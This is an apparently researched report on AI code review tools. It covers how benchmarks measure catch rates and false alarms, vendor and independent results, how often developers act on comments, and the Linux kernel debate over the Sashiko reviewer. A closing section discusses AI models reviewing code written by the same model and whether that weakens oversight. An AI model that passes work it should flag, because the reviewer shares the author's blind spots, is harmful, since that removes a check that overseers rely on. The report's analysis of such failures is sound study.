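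Some commercial features support human judgement, whether or not they came from critique-model research. CodeRabbit's homepage shows a queue that orders pull requests by priority and limits the first group to what each reviewer can handle in a day. McAleese and colleagues had tried something similar with ChatGPT's training data. People were more likely to find a real problem when they were sent the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores than when the answers were not prioritised. CodeRabbit's example queue appears to rank by urgency and dependencies between changes, and labels some pull requests for "deep review", which a person still has to do.

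## Catch rates on code with known bugs

To measure a catch rate, or recall, a tester needs pull requests whose bugs are already known. The tester runs the tool on each one, and a person or a language model decides whether any comment identifies the bug.

Results vary widely, even for a single product. Greptile's reviewer caught 82% of the known bugs in one test and 36% in another, although both tests took their code from the same five open-source projects. The tool had changed between the tests, but most of the gap probably comes from the testers' choices.

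### Where the bugs come from

One way to test the tools is to work backwards from bug fixes. For its *AI Code Review Benchmarks* (2025), Greptile took ten fixes from each of five projects, traced each one to the change that had introduced the bug, and reopened that change as a new pull request. Five tools then reviewed all 50 pull requests. The bugs are realistic because developers wrote them by accident and later thought them worth fixing. But the test treated each pull request as having only one bug, even if it had others.

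Qodo, which sells a competing tool, inserted its bugs instead. Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes using a language model to add 580 issues to 100 merged pull requests from eight projects. This gives the tester many bugs in known places, but, like CriticGPT's planted bugs, they may not resemble natural ones. At most 300 of the issues were functional bugs, one to three per pull request, and most of the rest violated the project's own coding rules.

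A third source is comments by human reviewers, which leave out the bugs that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this omission matters. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, built 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Reviewers had caught half the bugs before the merge, and the other half had slipped through and needed a later fix.

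All ten models tested did worse on the bugs that reviewers had missed than on those they had caught. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the caught bugs and 64.2% of the missed ones, an average of 71.9%. Its catch rate would therefore have been about 15 points higher in a test based only on reviewers' comments than in one based only on later fixes.

Some test cases are invalid even after careful filtering. Yang and colleagues attributed each bug to the last change made to the faulty lines, but that change may only have tidied them. They used a language model to remove such cases, then checked 40 of the remaining bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable. A perfect reviewer would therefore probably score a little under 100%.

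### How close a comment has to come

Older benchmarks compared the wording of a tool's comment with a human reviewer's, which can miss cases where the two agree. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer and OpenAI's Codex both warned that a function in a Telegram library would crash on certain malformed input. The two comments scored 0 out of 100 on a common measure of shared phrases.

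Most testers now ask a language model whether two comments describe the same problem. This is more sensible, but someone still has to decide what counts as the same. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a change limited some text to 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a field with no such limit. Claude Code also flagged the limit but suggested, among other things, raising it to 400. A model acting as judge counted the two comments as a match.

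Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule. They turned each human comment into an automated test, gave the tool's comments to a coding agent, and checked whether the agent's revised code passed. In this case the test required the type of field the reviewer had suggested, so Claude Code got no credit even though it had found the problem. Four tools (PR-Agent, Devin Review, Claude Code and Codex) together solved only about 40% of the tasks. That figure reflects whether a tool proposes the reviewer's fix as well as whether it finds the problem.

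Catch rates also depend on the judge. Yang and colleagues used a majority vote of three models from different companies, and the vote closely matched their own verdicts on 40 reviews. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of 584 known defects, found that some model judges are more lenient than others, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

Scores also depend on how many comments testers choose to count. On the bugs that human reviewers had caught, Opus 5 scored 48.3% when only its top comment counted and 86.0% when its top ten did. Yang and colleagues' headline figures count the top five, and they show Anthropic's models improving from 47.7% (Opus 4.6) to 71.9% (Opus 5) in about five months. With only the top comment counted, the improvement was from about 36% to 42%. Opus 4.6 wrote about two comments per review, and Opus 5 wrote about six. The extra comments clearly identified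 real bugs, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many of them were wrong.

### Real bugs that count as false alarms

An incomplete list of known bugs can make the worse of two tools look better. Suppose a pull request contains three bugs, but the testers know about only one. Tool A reports all three, while tool B reports only the known one. Both have a recall of 100%, but A's precision is 33% and B's is 100%, because two of A's comments match nothing on the list. With a complete list, A would score 100% on both measures and B's recall would fall to 33%.

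Some benchmarks count a correct report as a false positive if the defect isn't on their list of known bugs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and acknowledges that it scores correct reports of any other defect this way. Qodo also counts every comment outside its list as a false alarm, although its staff first looked for naturally occurring problems and added those they found to the list.

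This probably explains part of the low precision on SWR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests that Zeng and colleagues published in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a simple review method, had a recall of 14% and a precision of 10%. One combination of method and model averaged more than seven false positives per pull request. These models are old now, and many of the complaints were no doubt wrong or trivial, but the scores don't distinguish those from real problems that the human reviewers had not mentioned.

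Some researchers no longer count a comment as a false alarm just because it matches no known bug. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) does not report precision because an unmatched comment may still be valid. *CR-Bench-v2* counts correct reports of other defects separately, as "Valid Suggestions", so it can show that a tool's comments are good even when the tool misses most of the known bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but detected only 8.1% of the known defects, a low rate that a developer could not infer from the comments alone.

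However unmatched comments are counted, recall covers only known bugs, so finding a bug that nobody has found before does not raise a tool's recall. This also affects comparisons with people. Yang and colleagues report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, Opus 5 catches 71.9%, and the two together would catch 82.1%. The human figure is 50% because half of the collection consists of bugs that reviewers caught. The combined figure adds the 64.2% of the other half that Opus 5 caught. No person reviewed code with the tool's help, and a bug that only Opus 5 noticed could not count towards any of the three figures.

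### The same products on three tests

Several later tests built on Greptile's 50 pull requests. Augment, another vendor, reused them in December 2025. *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects* (Utture, 2025) reports that many of the pull requests contained several real issues missing from the original answer key, and that Augment added these by hand. Tenki's *AI Code Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) also used 50 pull requests from the same five projects, but scored 122 separate bugs. Where the table gives two figures, recall comes first and precision second.

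| Product | Greptile's test (50 bugs), recall only | Utture's test | Tenki's test (122 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | 82% | 45% / 45% | 36% / 16% |
| Cursor | 58% | 41% / 60% | 32% / 51% |
| GitHub Copilot | 54% | 34% / 20% | 25% / 19% |
| CodeRabbit | 44% | 43% / 36% | 29% / 25% |
| Graphite | 6% | not tested | 3% / 50% |

The longer answer keys explain much of the drop. Every product in the table caught more bugs in Tenki's test than in Greptile's, but scored lower because Tenki's test included more than twice as many. An 82% catch rate in Greptile's test means 41 bugs, while a 36% catch rate in Tenki's means 44. Copilot caught 27 bugs in Greptile's test and 30 in Tenki's.

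Greptile's test also ignored false alarms, so extra comments didn't lower a tool's score. In Tenki's test, if each catch took one comment, Greptile posted about 277 comments and caught 44 bugs, while Cursor posted about 76 and caught 39. A test that measures only recall ranks Greptile higher, but many developers would prefer Cursor.

Chance has a smaller effect. With 50 bugs, the margin of error on a catch rate is roughly 10 to 14 points either way. Cursor's two-bug lead over Copilot in Greptile's test therefore means very little, but a fall from 82% to 45% is too large to be luck. Greptile also did less well on critical bugs in that test than it did overall, tying with Cursor at 58%.

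### Vendor tests and independent tests

Greptile, Augment, Qodo and Tenki each came first in their own test. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, surveyed published results and found the same pattern throughout. Jai writes for DeepSource and discloses that the company also sells a review tool and publishes its own benchmark. The pattern can arise without dishonesty, because people who build a review tool have firm ideas about which bugs matter and what a good comment looks like, and they apply the same ideas when they choose the projects and write the answer key.

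Several of these vendors rank tools by F1, which combines precision and recall:

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

The F1 score is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a tool with 90% precision and 10% recall gets only 18%. Augment reported 59% for its own tool. Another vendor, Propel, ran its product on Augment's data and reported 64%. GitLab tried its reviewer on Qodo's pull requests and got 50.5%, about ten points below Qodo's own 60.1%. Propel and GitLab at least did not choose the bugs, though they ran the tests themselves.

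The next table sets the vendors' tests beside the academic ones. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Test | Run by | Known bugs | Reviewers tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | Vendor | 50 | 5 products | 6–82% | — |
| Utture | Vendor | 50 pull requests | 7 products | 29–55% | 20–68% |
| Qodo | Vendor | 580 issues | 8 products | best F1 60% | — |
| Tenki | Vendor | 122 | 7 products | 3–69% | 16–51% |
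| Zeng and colleagues | Academics | 1,000 pull requests | Research tools, 2025 models | 14% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Academics and SonarSource | — | 4 products | about 40% together | — |
| Yang and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft | 1,000 public | 10 models | 33–72% | — |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | Researchers | 584 | 2 research set-ups, 1 product | up to about a third | — |

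Not all the academic results are lower than the vendors'. The large gap between *CR-Bench-v2* and Yang and colleagues' test probably has a lot to do with tool access. The two research set-ups in *CR-Bench-v2* could not use tools or run code, while the models in Yang and colleagues' test could explore the whole project. Reviewing over several rounds is even harder. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) followed defects through successive discussions and corrections, and the two existing review systems it tested had consistently low recall.

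The tests also vary in how independent they are. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Yang and colleagues ran their models mainly in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, which did better than Anthropic's equivalent. Martian, which has no product in the ranking, runs *Code Review Bench*, but its fixed test derives from the same 50 pull requests that Greptile collected. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* notes that a new ranking on that collection isn't a fully independent replication, and puts its current answer key at 173 issues. Martian also ranks tools by whether developers act on their comments, and CodeRabbit advertises its first place in this second ranking. That ranking doesn't measure catch rates, because nobody knows how many bugs its pull requests contained.

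### Public code and private code

The five projects in Greptile's collection and their fixes are all public. A model trained on a fix could recognise the bug without working it out, which Martian lists as a known weakness of its fixed test. Yang and colleagues deleted each project's later history so that a reviewer could not look up the answer, but this cannot remove any fixes a model learned during training.

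They therefore built another 800 tasks from two private code bases at a large company, which the models could not have seen. Performance fell by up to 25.5%. The models may have remembered some of the public code, but the private tasks also differed in other ways. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, and this difference alone explained a fifth of the gap. The private projects were also more than 30 times larger. Whatever the cause, a company with a big private code base should expect a lower catch rate than the public benchmarks suggest.

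Frontier models usually open the right file but often miss the bug in it. In the public tasks, they inspected the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. Sometimes the pull request misled them. In a pull request from Selenium, a browser-testing project, every model approved a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

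### GPT-6 Astra in CodeRabbit's test

Newer models keep scoring higher, though not always by as much as the announcements imply. In *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026) compared three models for CodeRabbit in September, counting a bug as caught only if a developer could act on the model's report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught 61.3% of the labelled bugs, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0%, and Opus 5 50.2%. CodeRabbit says Astra caught about 4% more bugs than Sol, a relative gain equal to just over two extra bugs in every hundred.

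On a harder set of bugs that involved several files, Astra caught 57.1%, Sol 47.6% and Opus 5 42.9%. These percentages match 12, 10 and 9 bugs out of 21, though a larger set could produce the same figures. If there were only 21 bugs, Astra's 20% relative advantage over Sol is a difference of two bugs. Thorelli and Al-Hossami call the evaluation early and directional.

Yang and colleagues, who published in October, tested the other two models but not Astra, and got the opposite order. Opus 5 caught 71.9% of their bugs and Sol about 57%. The two tests used different bugs and scoring rules, and CodeRabbit probably gave the models different instructions than Yang and colleagues did. Sol also wrote about half as many comments as Opus 5 in Yang and colleagues' test, though Opus 5 was ahead even when only the top comment counted. A buyer can't infer from either result which model will review better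 inside another product.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use many real bugs, including some that human reviewers missed. At a catch rate of 70%, a test with 50 bugs has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and one with 1,000 has about 3. Some of the code should be private or very recent. Vendors should not have tuned their tools on any of the code, which rules out some otherwise sensible internal tests. According to Qodo, for example, CodeRabbit adjusted its use of GPT-5.1 after studying failures on its own set of 25 difficult pull requests.

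In a fair comparison, every tool would review the same pull requests at its default settings, more than once because results vary between runs. People who did not know which tool had written each comment would judge all the comments, not just those that matched known bugs. When they confirmed a new bug, they would add it to the list of known bugs and rescore every tool. The testers would publish the comments and verdicts, and would have no stake in the result.

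No test in the table does all of this. Yang and colleagues have the best collection of bugs, but they tested models rather than review products and did not score false alarms. They suggest that teams apply their method to their own repositories. A team could run two or three tools on the changes that introduced the bugs it fixed last year, then ask the engineers who know that code to judge the comments with the product names removed.

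## How often developers act on the comments, and what they complain about

A team can test a tool on bugs it has already fixed, but it doesn't yet know which bugs are in its open pull requests. Vendors and researchers therefore track how developers respond to the tool's comments. The usual measure is the action rate, the share of comments followed by a code change that addresses them. It is easy to collect from thousands of projects, but almost everyone who publishes an action rate defines it differently.

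### What the vendors report

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues (OpenAI) | 52.7% | Comments that the author addressed with a code change | Apparently OpenAI's own |
| Anthropic | Under 1% | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Anthropic's own |
| Zhao (Cursor) | 31–78%, depending on the product | Comments addressed by the time of the merge, according to a language model | Public repositories |

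OpenAI's figure suggests that authors leave nearly half the comments alone, while Anthropic's suggests that engineers dispute almost none. Both could be true of the same tool. Suppose it posts 1,000 comments, and authors fix 527, mark 8 as incorrect and leave the other 465 unanswered. Its action rate is 52.7%, and engineers have marked 0.8% of its comments as incorrect. Neither figure shows what, if anything, was wrong with the 465.

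Anthropic's figure also doesn't measure nitpicks, because they are not incorrect. The company reports that its tool finds something in 84% of the company's own pull requests over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings. The share of all its pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. The tool therefore comments a good deal more than people did, but these numbers don't measure how often engineers changed the code as a result. Customers can see an acceptance rate for their own projects.

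Cursor's comparison, published in April 2026, put its own Bugbot first at 78%, followed by Greptile (63%), CodeRabbit (49%), Copilot (47%), Codex (45%) and Google's Gemini Code Assist (31%). Cursor examined between 11,000 and 50,000 pull requests for each product, so chance is not the problem. But each rate comes from the repositories that use that product, so the tools were not reviewing the same code. Cursor also tests whether changes to Bugbot raise this rate and releases those that do, while its rivals may have been aiming at something else.

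OpenAI's own rate for Codex is higher than the one Cursor calculated. OpenAI's developers work alongside the people who built the tool, and they often had Codex make the change, so acting on a comment took little effort.

### What independent studies found

The independent figures are mostly lower. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 AI reviewers that projects can run through GitHub's automation service and found 22,326 comments in 178 established repositories. More than a third of those repositories had set up a tool but showed no comments from it.

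The main analysis covered only English comments on merged pull requests, which left 4,486 comments by four tools in 51 repositories. It compared these with 1,166 comments by human reviewers in the same repositories over the same periods. Language models then classified each comment by whether later changes to the file had addressed it, and their classifications matched human judgements in more than 90% of the cases that people also checked.

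Developers addressed 60% of the human comments. For the four tools, the rates were 0.9%, 4.2%, 6.5% and 19.2%, with CodeRabbit's early open-source reviewer the highest. The most popular tool, ChatGPT-CodeReview, sent the model a short, generic request for a brief review, and about 40% of its comments were too vague to act on. These tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and mostly read only the diff, so the results are for an older generation of software that current products have replaced.

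*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied more recent tools. It used 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. It counted a bot as an AI reviewer only from the date its maker announced agentic abilities. AI reviewers started 155,397 of the conversations. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of those from people.

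That comparison covers only ready-made replacement code, which GitHub lets an author accept with a click. AI reviewers made 88,011 such suggestions and people made 25,673. A suggestion counted as adopted only if the pull request was merged and the merged code resembled the suggested text more than the original. A suggestion therefore counted as rejected if the author agreed with the comment but fixed the bug in another way.

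Zhong and colleagues also used a broader measure, which counted any later change that addressed the comment. On human-written code, 24.5% of the AI reviewers' opening comments led directly to such a change, compared with 47.6% for human reviewers. The human rate was about twice the AI rate, a smaller gap than for ready-made code, where it was more than three times as high.

Some of the remaining gap may exist because developers can usually ignore a bot without consequences, whatever the quality of its comments. A human reviewer can withhold approval until the author deals with a comment, and the author has to go on working with that person.

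Developers adopted AI suggestions about defects and about general code improvements at nearly the same rate, 16.7% and 16.8%. The 16.6% adoption rate is weak evidence about Cursor's Bugbot, however, because few of its comments could have been counted. In a sample of comments from each product, 86% of Cursor's pointed out a weakness without proposing an improvement.

### The same products, counted differently

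A third measure of whether developers act on comments is GitHub's "resolved" status, which someone sets by clicking a button that closes a discussion. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for 54,713 comments in 341 popular Python projects. Three of the products it covers also appear in Cursor's comparison.

| Product | Zhao: addressed by the merge | Cynthia and colleagues: discussion marked as resolved |
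|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78% | 67% |
| GitHub Copilot | 47% | 73% |
| Codex | 45% | 55% |

Copilot is far behind Bugbot on one measure and ahead of it on the other. This may be partly because the two studies used different repositories. Developers can also click "resolved" on a comment that is wrong or that nobody intends to address. Cursor's method looks for a change in the code, so it is closer to what a buyer wants to know, provided the language model judges correctly.

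Pull request merge rates are a cruder measure. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) examined pull requests written by coding agents. When only bots had commented, 45% were merged (127 of 281), compared with 68% (804 of 1,176) when only people had. Chowdhury and Ferdous recommend against replacing human reviewers with bots.

Poor comments might have caused some developers to give up, but a simpler explanation is that people tend to look at the changes they want. If nobody on a project cares about a pull request, it will get only automatic comments, and it probably won't be merged regardless of those comments.

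To test whether noise was to blame, Chowdhury and Ferdous scored the comments on the 98 bot-reviewed pull requests that were closed without merging. They counted a comment as "signal" if it contained keywords for serious problems, such as crashes, security holes or poor performance, and they checked the matches by hand. In 60% of these pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments counted as signal. A comment that described a real bug in other words would have counted as noise. More importantly, they did not score the comments on the 127 merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. The bots also included conventional security scanners, such as GitHub's own, which had commented on 36 of the 98 pull requests.

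### Ignored comments and accepted comments

For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 CodeRabbit comments from 239 open-source projects, up to September 2025. Developers had replied to 31,073 of them, about 9%. The researchers sorted the replies with a language model that they had checked against their own labels. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they answered, rejected 56.3%, and used the other 7.3% to start a discussion with colleagues. The overall acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on how the unanswered comments are counted.

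In 7,570 cases, the developer rejected the comment because the problem did not exist. That is 24% of the comments with replies but only 2.3% of all the comments. The real false-alarm rate could be higher or lower than either figure, because developers may have fixed some of the bugs in the 301,620 comments without replies and never read others.

Anthropic's figure of under 1% has the same weakness if engineers rarely rate findings. An engineer must confirm that a finding is wrong before marking it incorrect, and marking it does little for their own pull request. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 85–87% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended with the opening comment. OpenAI reports that over 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive, but that figure also excludes everyone who did not react.

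Some comments that developers leave unresolved are correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to a comment but nobody had marked it as resolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment, usually by fixing the code. In another 25, the developer agreed but postponed the work. Only 67 of the comments, or 14%, were plainly incorrect.

Zhong and colleagues similarly examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a response. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem differently, and in 11.2% the developer said it was fixed but the researchers could find no matching change. So roughly a third of these comments may still have prompted a fix. Both samples include only comments that received a reply, so the findings cannot be extended to the majority that received none.

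The comments developers accept may not matter much. A tool that corrected a hundred spelling mistakes could have an action rate of 100% without preventing a single bug, while one that found a serious security hole and nine trivial problems might score 10% if developers fixed only the hole. Copilot's 73% and Cursor's 67% are rates for rather different kinds of advice. Among Copilot's resolved comments, Cynthia and colleagues classed 20% as being about documentation and 18% as reports of missing or faulty functions. For Codex and Cursor, the share reporting missing or faulty functions was 88%.

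A convincing false alarm may also lead a developer to break working code, as iabervon warned, and an action rate would count that as a success. When a coding agent makes the fixes, a high rate may only show that the agent follows instructions. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines to a file, compared with 0.09 for human suggestions. The AI suggestions also made the code very slightly more complex, while the human ones made it slightly simpler. These differences are tiny, and some fixes need extra code, but the results suggest that adoption alone is poor evidence of improvement.

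### What developers object to

False alarms were the most common reason developers rejected comments in Lin and colleagues' study, accounting for 43% of rejections. In one example, CodeRabbit reported a critical bug in a web page that loads questions in batches, warning that the page would keep requesting batches forever. The developer replied that the server signals whether there is another batch, so the loop ends by itself. CodeRabbit had analyzed the page correctly but had not accounted for the server's behavior.

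Most false alarms seem to be of this kind. Of the 67 incorrect comments that Cynthia and colleagues found, only four involved something the tool had made up. One of these warned that a change had removed Java setup steps that had never been there. In the other 63, the tool misread real code or flagged something that was fine. Even a tool that can read the whole repository may have no information about a server whose code is kept elsewhere.

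Looking for bugs also produces more false alarms than suggesting tidier code. In Lin and colleagues' data, developers rejected 36% of comments about how the program works as mistaken, redundant or beyond the scope of the change, compared with 25% of comments about maintainability. The overall rejection rates for the two kinds of comment were almost identical, because developers more often rejected maintainability comments as a matter of taste.

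About 42% of the rejections in the CodeRabbit study concerned advice that was correct but unwanted. One developer had left out error handling on purpose because the code was a prototype. A teammate would probably have known that and not commented. Another developer had written a series of similar checks one by one, and CodeRabbit suggested shortening them with a loop, in a comment it labelled a nitpick. The developer thought the checks were readable as they were.

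The volume of comments makes all of this worse, and the way a tool's success is counted can hide the problem. Linux kernel developers, who email each other changes instead of opening pull requests, argued publicly about this in spring 2026. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* describes how Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring authors to respond to comments from Sashiko, an AI reviewer built for the kernel. Other maintainers, particularly Lorenzo Stoakes, objected.

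Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Stoakes replied that this was the share of reviews that found a real bug, not the share of comments that were right. Suppose Sashiko writes ten reviews with five comments each, and six of the reviews find at least one real bug. If every comment in those six is right, 30 of the 50 comments are right, or 60%. If each of the six has just one correct comment, only 6 of the 50 are right, or 12%. If each false alarm takes five minutes to refute, authors would spend a little over three minutes per real bug in the first case and 37 minutes in the second. Authors who are allowed to ignore the tool can avoid most of that work, but Morton's proposal would not let them.

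Developers also complain about repeated comments. Of the 16 tools that Sun and colleagues examined, 11 reread the entire pull request on every run, and only three kept track of what they had already reviewed. A comment that an author had dismissed could easily reappear after the next push. Newer products try to prevent this, with mixed success. Lin and colleagues quote a developer who told CodeRabbit that the problem already had a ticket, and that the developer had previously asked it to record the matter there. Other developers had to point out that the code already contained the fix, including one who wrote that the check was "4 lines above".

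The kernel developers disagreed about whether refuting a comment always wastes time. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a discussion under the LWN article, pm215 (2026) accepted that human reviewers also raise false alarms, but argued that answering a person passes on knowledge, whereas a tool's false alarms are "pure loss". In the same discussion, pbonzini found the effort similar to answering a maintainer, whose mistaken objections "we just call … questions". Sashiko had found six things worth changing in a recent set of pbonzini's patches, including a few small bugs.

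calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, went further and described rejecting false alarms as often a useful exercise, while conceding that someone in a hurry might see only the cost. The same developer had let some of Sashiko's confusing proposals cause confusion. pm215's objection is weaker for tools that remember corrections, as Bugbot can, because the next developer may then be spared the same comment. It holds in full for a tool that starts afresh each time.

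Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of articles and forum threads for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and warned that such writing over-represents vocal early adopters and includes a good deal of vendor advocacy.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) received survey answers from 2,590 developers at Microsoft in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among the roughly 1,200 who described how they respond to AI comments on the pull requests they review, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid or relevant, 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and 51% had endorsed or added to useful ones. Only 4% mostly ignored them. If that is true elsewhere, developers spent time reading many of the AI comments that went unanswered on open-source projects. Of those asked, 78% thought AI review had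 improved the quality of their reviewing and 4% thought it had made it worse.

### Which comments lead to changes

Developers act most readily on comments that tell them exactly what to change. In Sun and colleagues' data, they addressed 23% of the specific AI comments that consisted mostly of code, compared with 4% of those that contained none. They addressed comments on particular lines more often than comments about a whole file, and shorter comments somewhat more often than longer ones. Cynthia and colleagues likewise found that a ready-made code suggestion was the strongest predictor of whether developers acted on a comment, and that they acted less often on long and complex comments.

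This does not prove that adding code to a comment makes an author more likely to act on it. Tools can most easily write fixes for simple problems, which authors might have fixed anyway. Zhong and colleagues' 16.6% rate is for comments that all contained ready-made code, so including code does not guarantee that an author will act on a comment.

Developers also act on more comments when somebody asked for the review. For ChatGPT-CodeReview, they addressed 12.8% of the specific comments when a developer started the review manually, and 6.8% when it ran automatically. People presumably ask for a review when they are unsure of the code and have time to read the answer. A team that switched to manual reviews to raise this rate would lose comments on changes whose authors were wrongly confident.

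Developers with more experience on a project act on AI comments less often. Those with few earlier contributions addressed 16% of specific AI comments, while the most experienced addressed 3%. The rate for human comments fell proportionally less, from 80% to 61%. Experienced developers may ignore bots out of habit, but generic advice is also likely to be less useful to someone who knows the project well.

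Arguing with the tool seldom leads to a code change. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 19% of conversations ended in a related change after a person replied to the AI reviewer, but only 7% did after a further exchange. Sun and colleagues describe an exception. CodeRabbit's early tool proposed a test requiring the first and last times in a reduced data set to match the original exactly. A senior developer objected that rounding would make the test fail. The tool then proposed allowing a small difference, and the developer added the test.

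### Change since 2024

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan et al., 2024), one of the earliest industrial studies, found that developers at one company accepted and implemented 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments, a higher rate than almost any later study reported. Most of those surveyed thought code quality had improved. Developers made 88 sets of changes after the tool had commented but before a human reviewer had, so it probably saved some reviewers from pointing out the same problems.

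Yet the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes before the company introduced the tool to 8 hours 20 minutes afterwards. In one project it rose from 2 hours 48 minutes to 4 hours 38 minutes, while in another it fell from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. The obvious explanation for the overall rise is the time spent dealing with extra comments, but the projects may also have changed in other ways between the two periods. The opposite results in the two projects suggest that the effect depends heavily on the team. A longer wait may be worthwhile if the developer spends it fixing real bugs.

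The 73.8% and the 16.6% from 2026 don't show that the tools have become worse, because the studies counted different things in different places. Changes within a single product are better evidence, and they suggest improvement. Between September 2023 and September 2025, the share of answered CodeRabbit comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month, or about 12.5 points in total. By Cursor's count, developers resolved 52% of the bugs Bugbot reported in July 2025 and 78% in April 2026. Both companies replaced the models behind their tools during those periods, and Cursor also redesigned Bugbot and tuned it to raise the resolution rate.

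The complaints have also changed. Among the CodeRabbit comments that developers rejected, the share that were mistaken, redundant or out of scope fell by about 7.5 percentage points over the two years, while the share that clashed with the developer's preferences or deliberate choices rose by the same amount. Rejections also became less common overall, so developers were getting fewer invalid comments. Technically sound advice that developers don't want may be harder to reduce with a better model, because the reason for a choice is often not written down anywhere the tool can read.

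Some, but not all, kernel developers also became less critical of Sashiko. In March 2026, one maintainer wrote in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that false alarms had to come down "a fair bit" before Sashiko sent reviews by email, but thought it would probably be ready soon. In May, a developer in the mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements* was still complaining about its many false alarms and misleading comments. Another message in that thread reported that the developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, had tried sending the reviews only to each patch's author and the maintainer. They were satisfied that false alarms were now few enough, and decided to accept Sashiko's reviews for ext4 patches.

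## When the same model writes and reviews the code

Coding agents write many of the changes that AI review tools read, and often the same model does both jobs. A reviewer adds most when its mistakes differ from the author's. A reviewer that generally catches 60% of bugs would leave four in a program that has 10. But if five of the 10 come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares with the author, it misses those five and catches 60% of the others, so seven remain.

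Running that reviewer again may remove the last two ordinary bugs, but the five caused by the misunderstanding will remain no matter how often it runs. A different reviewer with the same 60% catch rate but without the misunderstanding would leave only about three of the seven.

On public GitHub, most AI reviews of AI-written code come from the product that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents between January 2024 and April 2026. AI tools had reviewed 248,641 of them, and in 208,145 cases the author and a reviewer were the same product. Copilot accounts for most of these same-product cases. In a smaller sample, Zhong and colleagues found that the same agent wrote and reviewed the code in 94% of the conversations where an agent reviewed an agent's code.

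One product may run several models and two products may share one, so knowing that the same product wrote and reviewed the code doesn't tell us whether the same model did. These counts also don't suggest that products review their own work more leniently. Three of the four reviewers that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare left, on average, 58–65% more comments on their own product's pull requests than on other products'. However, the two groups of pull requests were not matched for size or language, and most of the difference came from a minority of pull requests with very many comments.

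### Why checking can be easier than writing

A model can find bugs in its own code partly because refuting a change takes less work than writing one. A model writing a retry loop has to make it work for every reply a server might send. To prove the loop wrong, a reviewer needs only one reply that breaks it, such as a rejection that includes no waiting time. According to Trębacz and colleagues, writing a correct change often takes a broad search and many tokens, while refuting one usually takes a few targeted guesses and checks.

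This advantage disappears when the change is sound. To establish that the loop is correct, the reviewer has to cover every case, just as the author did. A comment with a working counterexample is therefore much stronger evidence than a review with no comments.

The reviewer also has to pick the right case to test. Some bugs are slips, and a model may well catch them when it rereads its code. Others come from a wrong rule that the model learned in training, which it will apply both in writing the code and in reviewing it.

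Running the program can expose such a mistake, but AI reviewers rarely do this. In Yang and colleagues' tests, running code made up about 8% of the reviewers' actions, and reading and searching made up 75%. In one exception, Claude Opus 5 reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp by fetching about 25 archived web pages and running the new code. It found that the code could extract video IDs from only two of the nine livestream pages it tested, a bug that other models had missed.

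### Codex reviewing Codex

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The researchers conclude that the reviewer is "similarly effective" on both, and take this as a sign that oversight is "not being meaningfully weakened".

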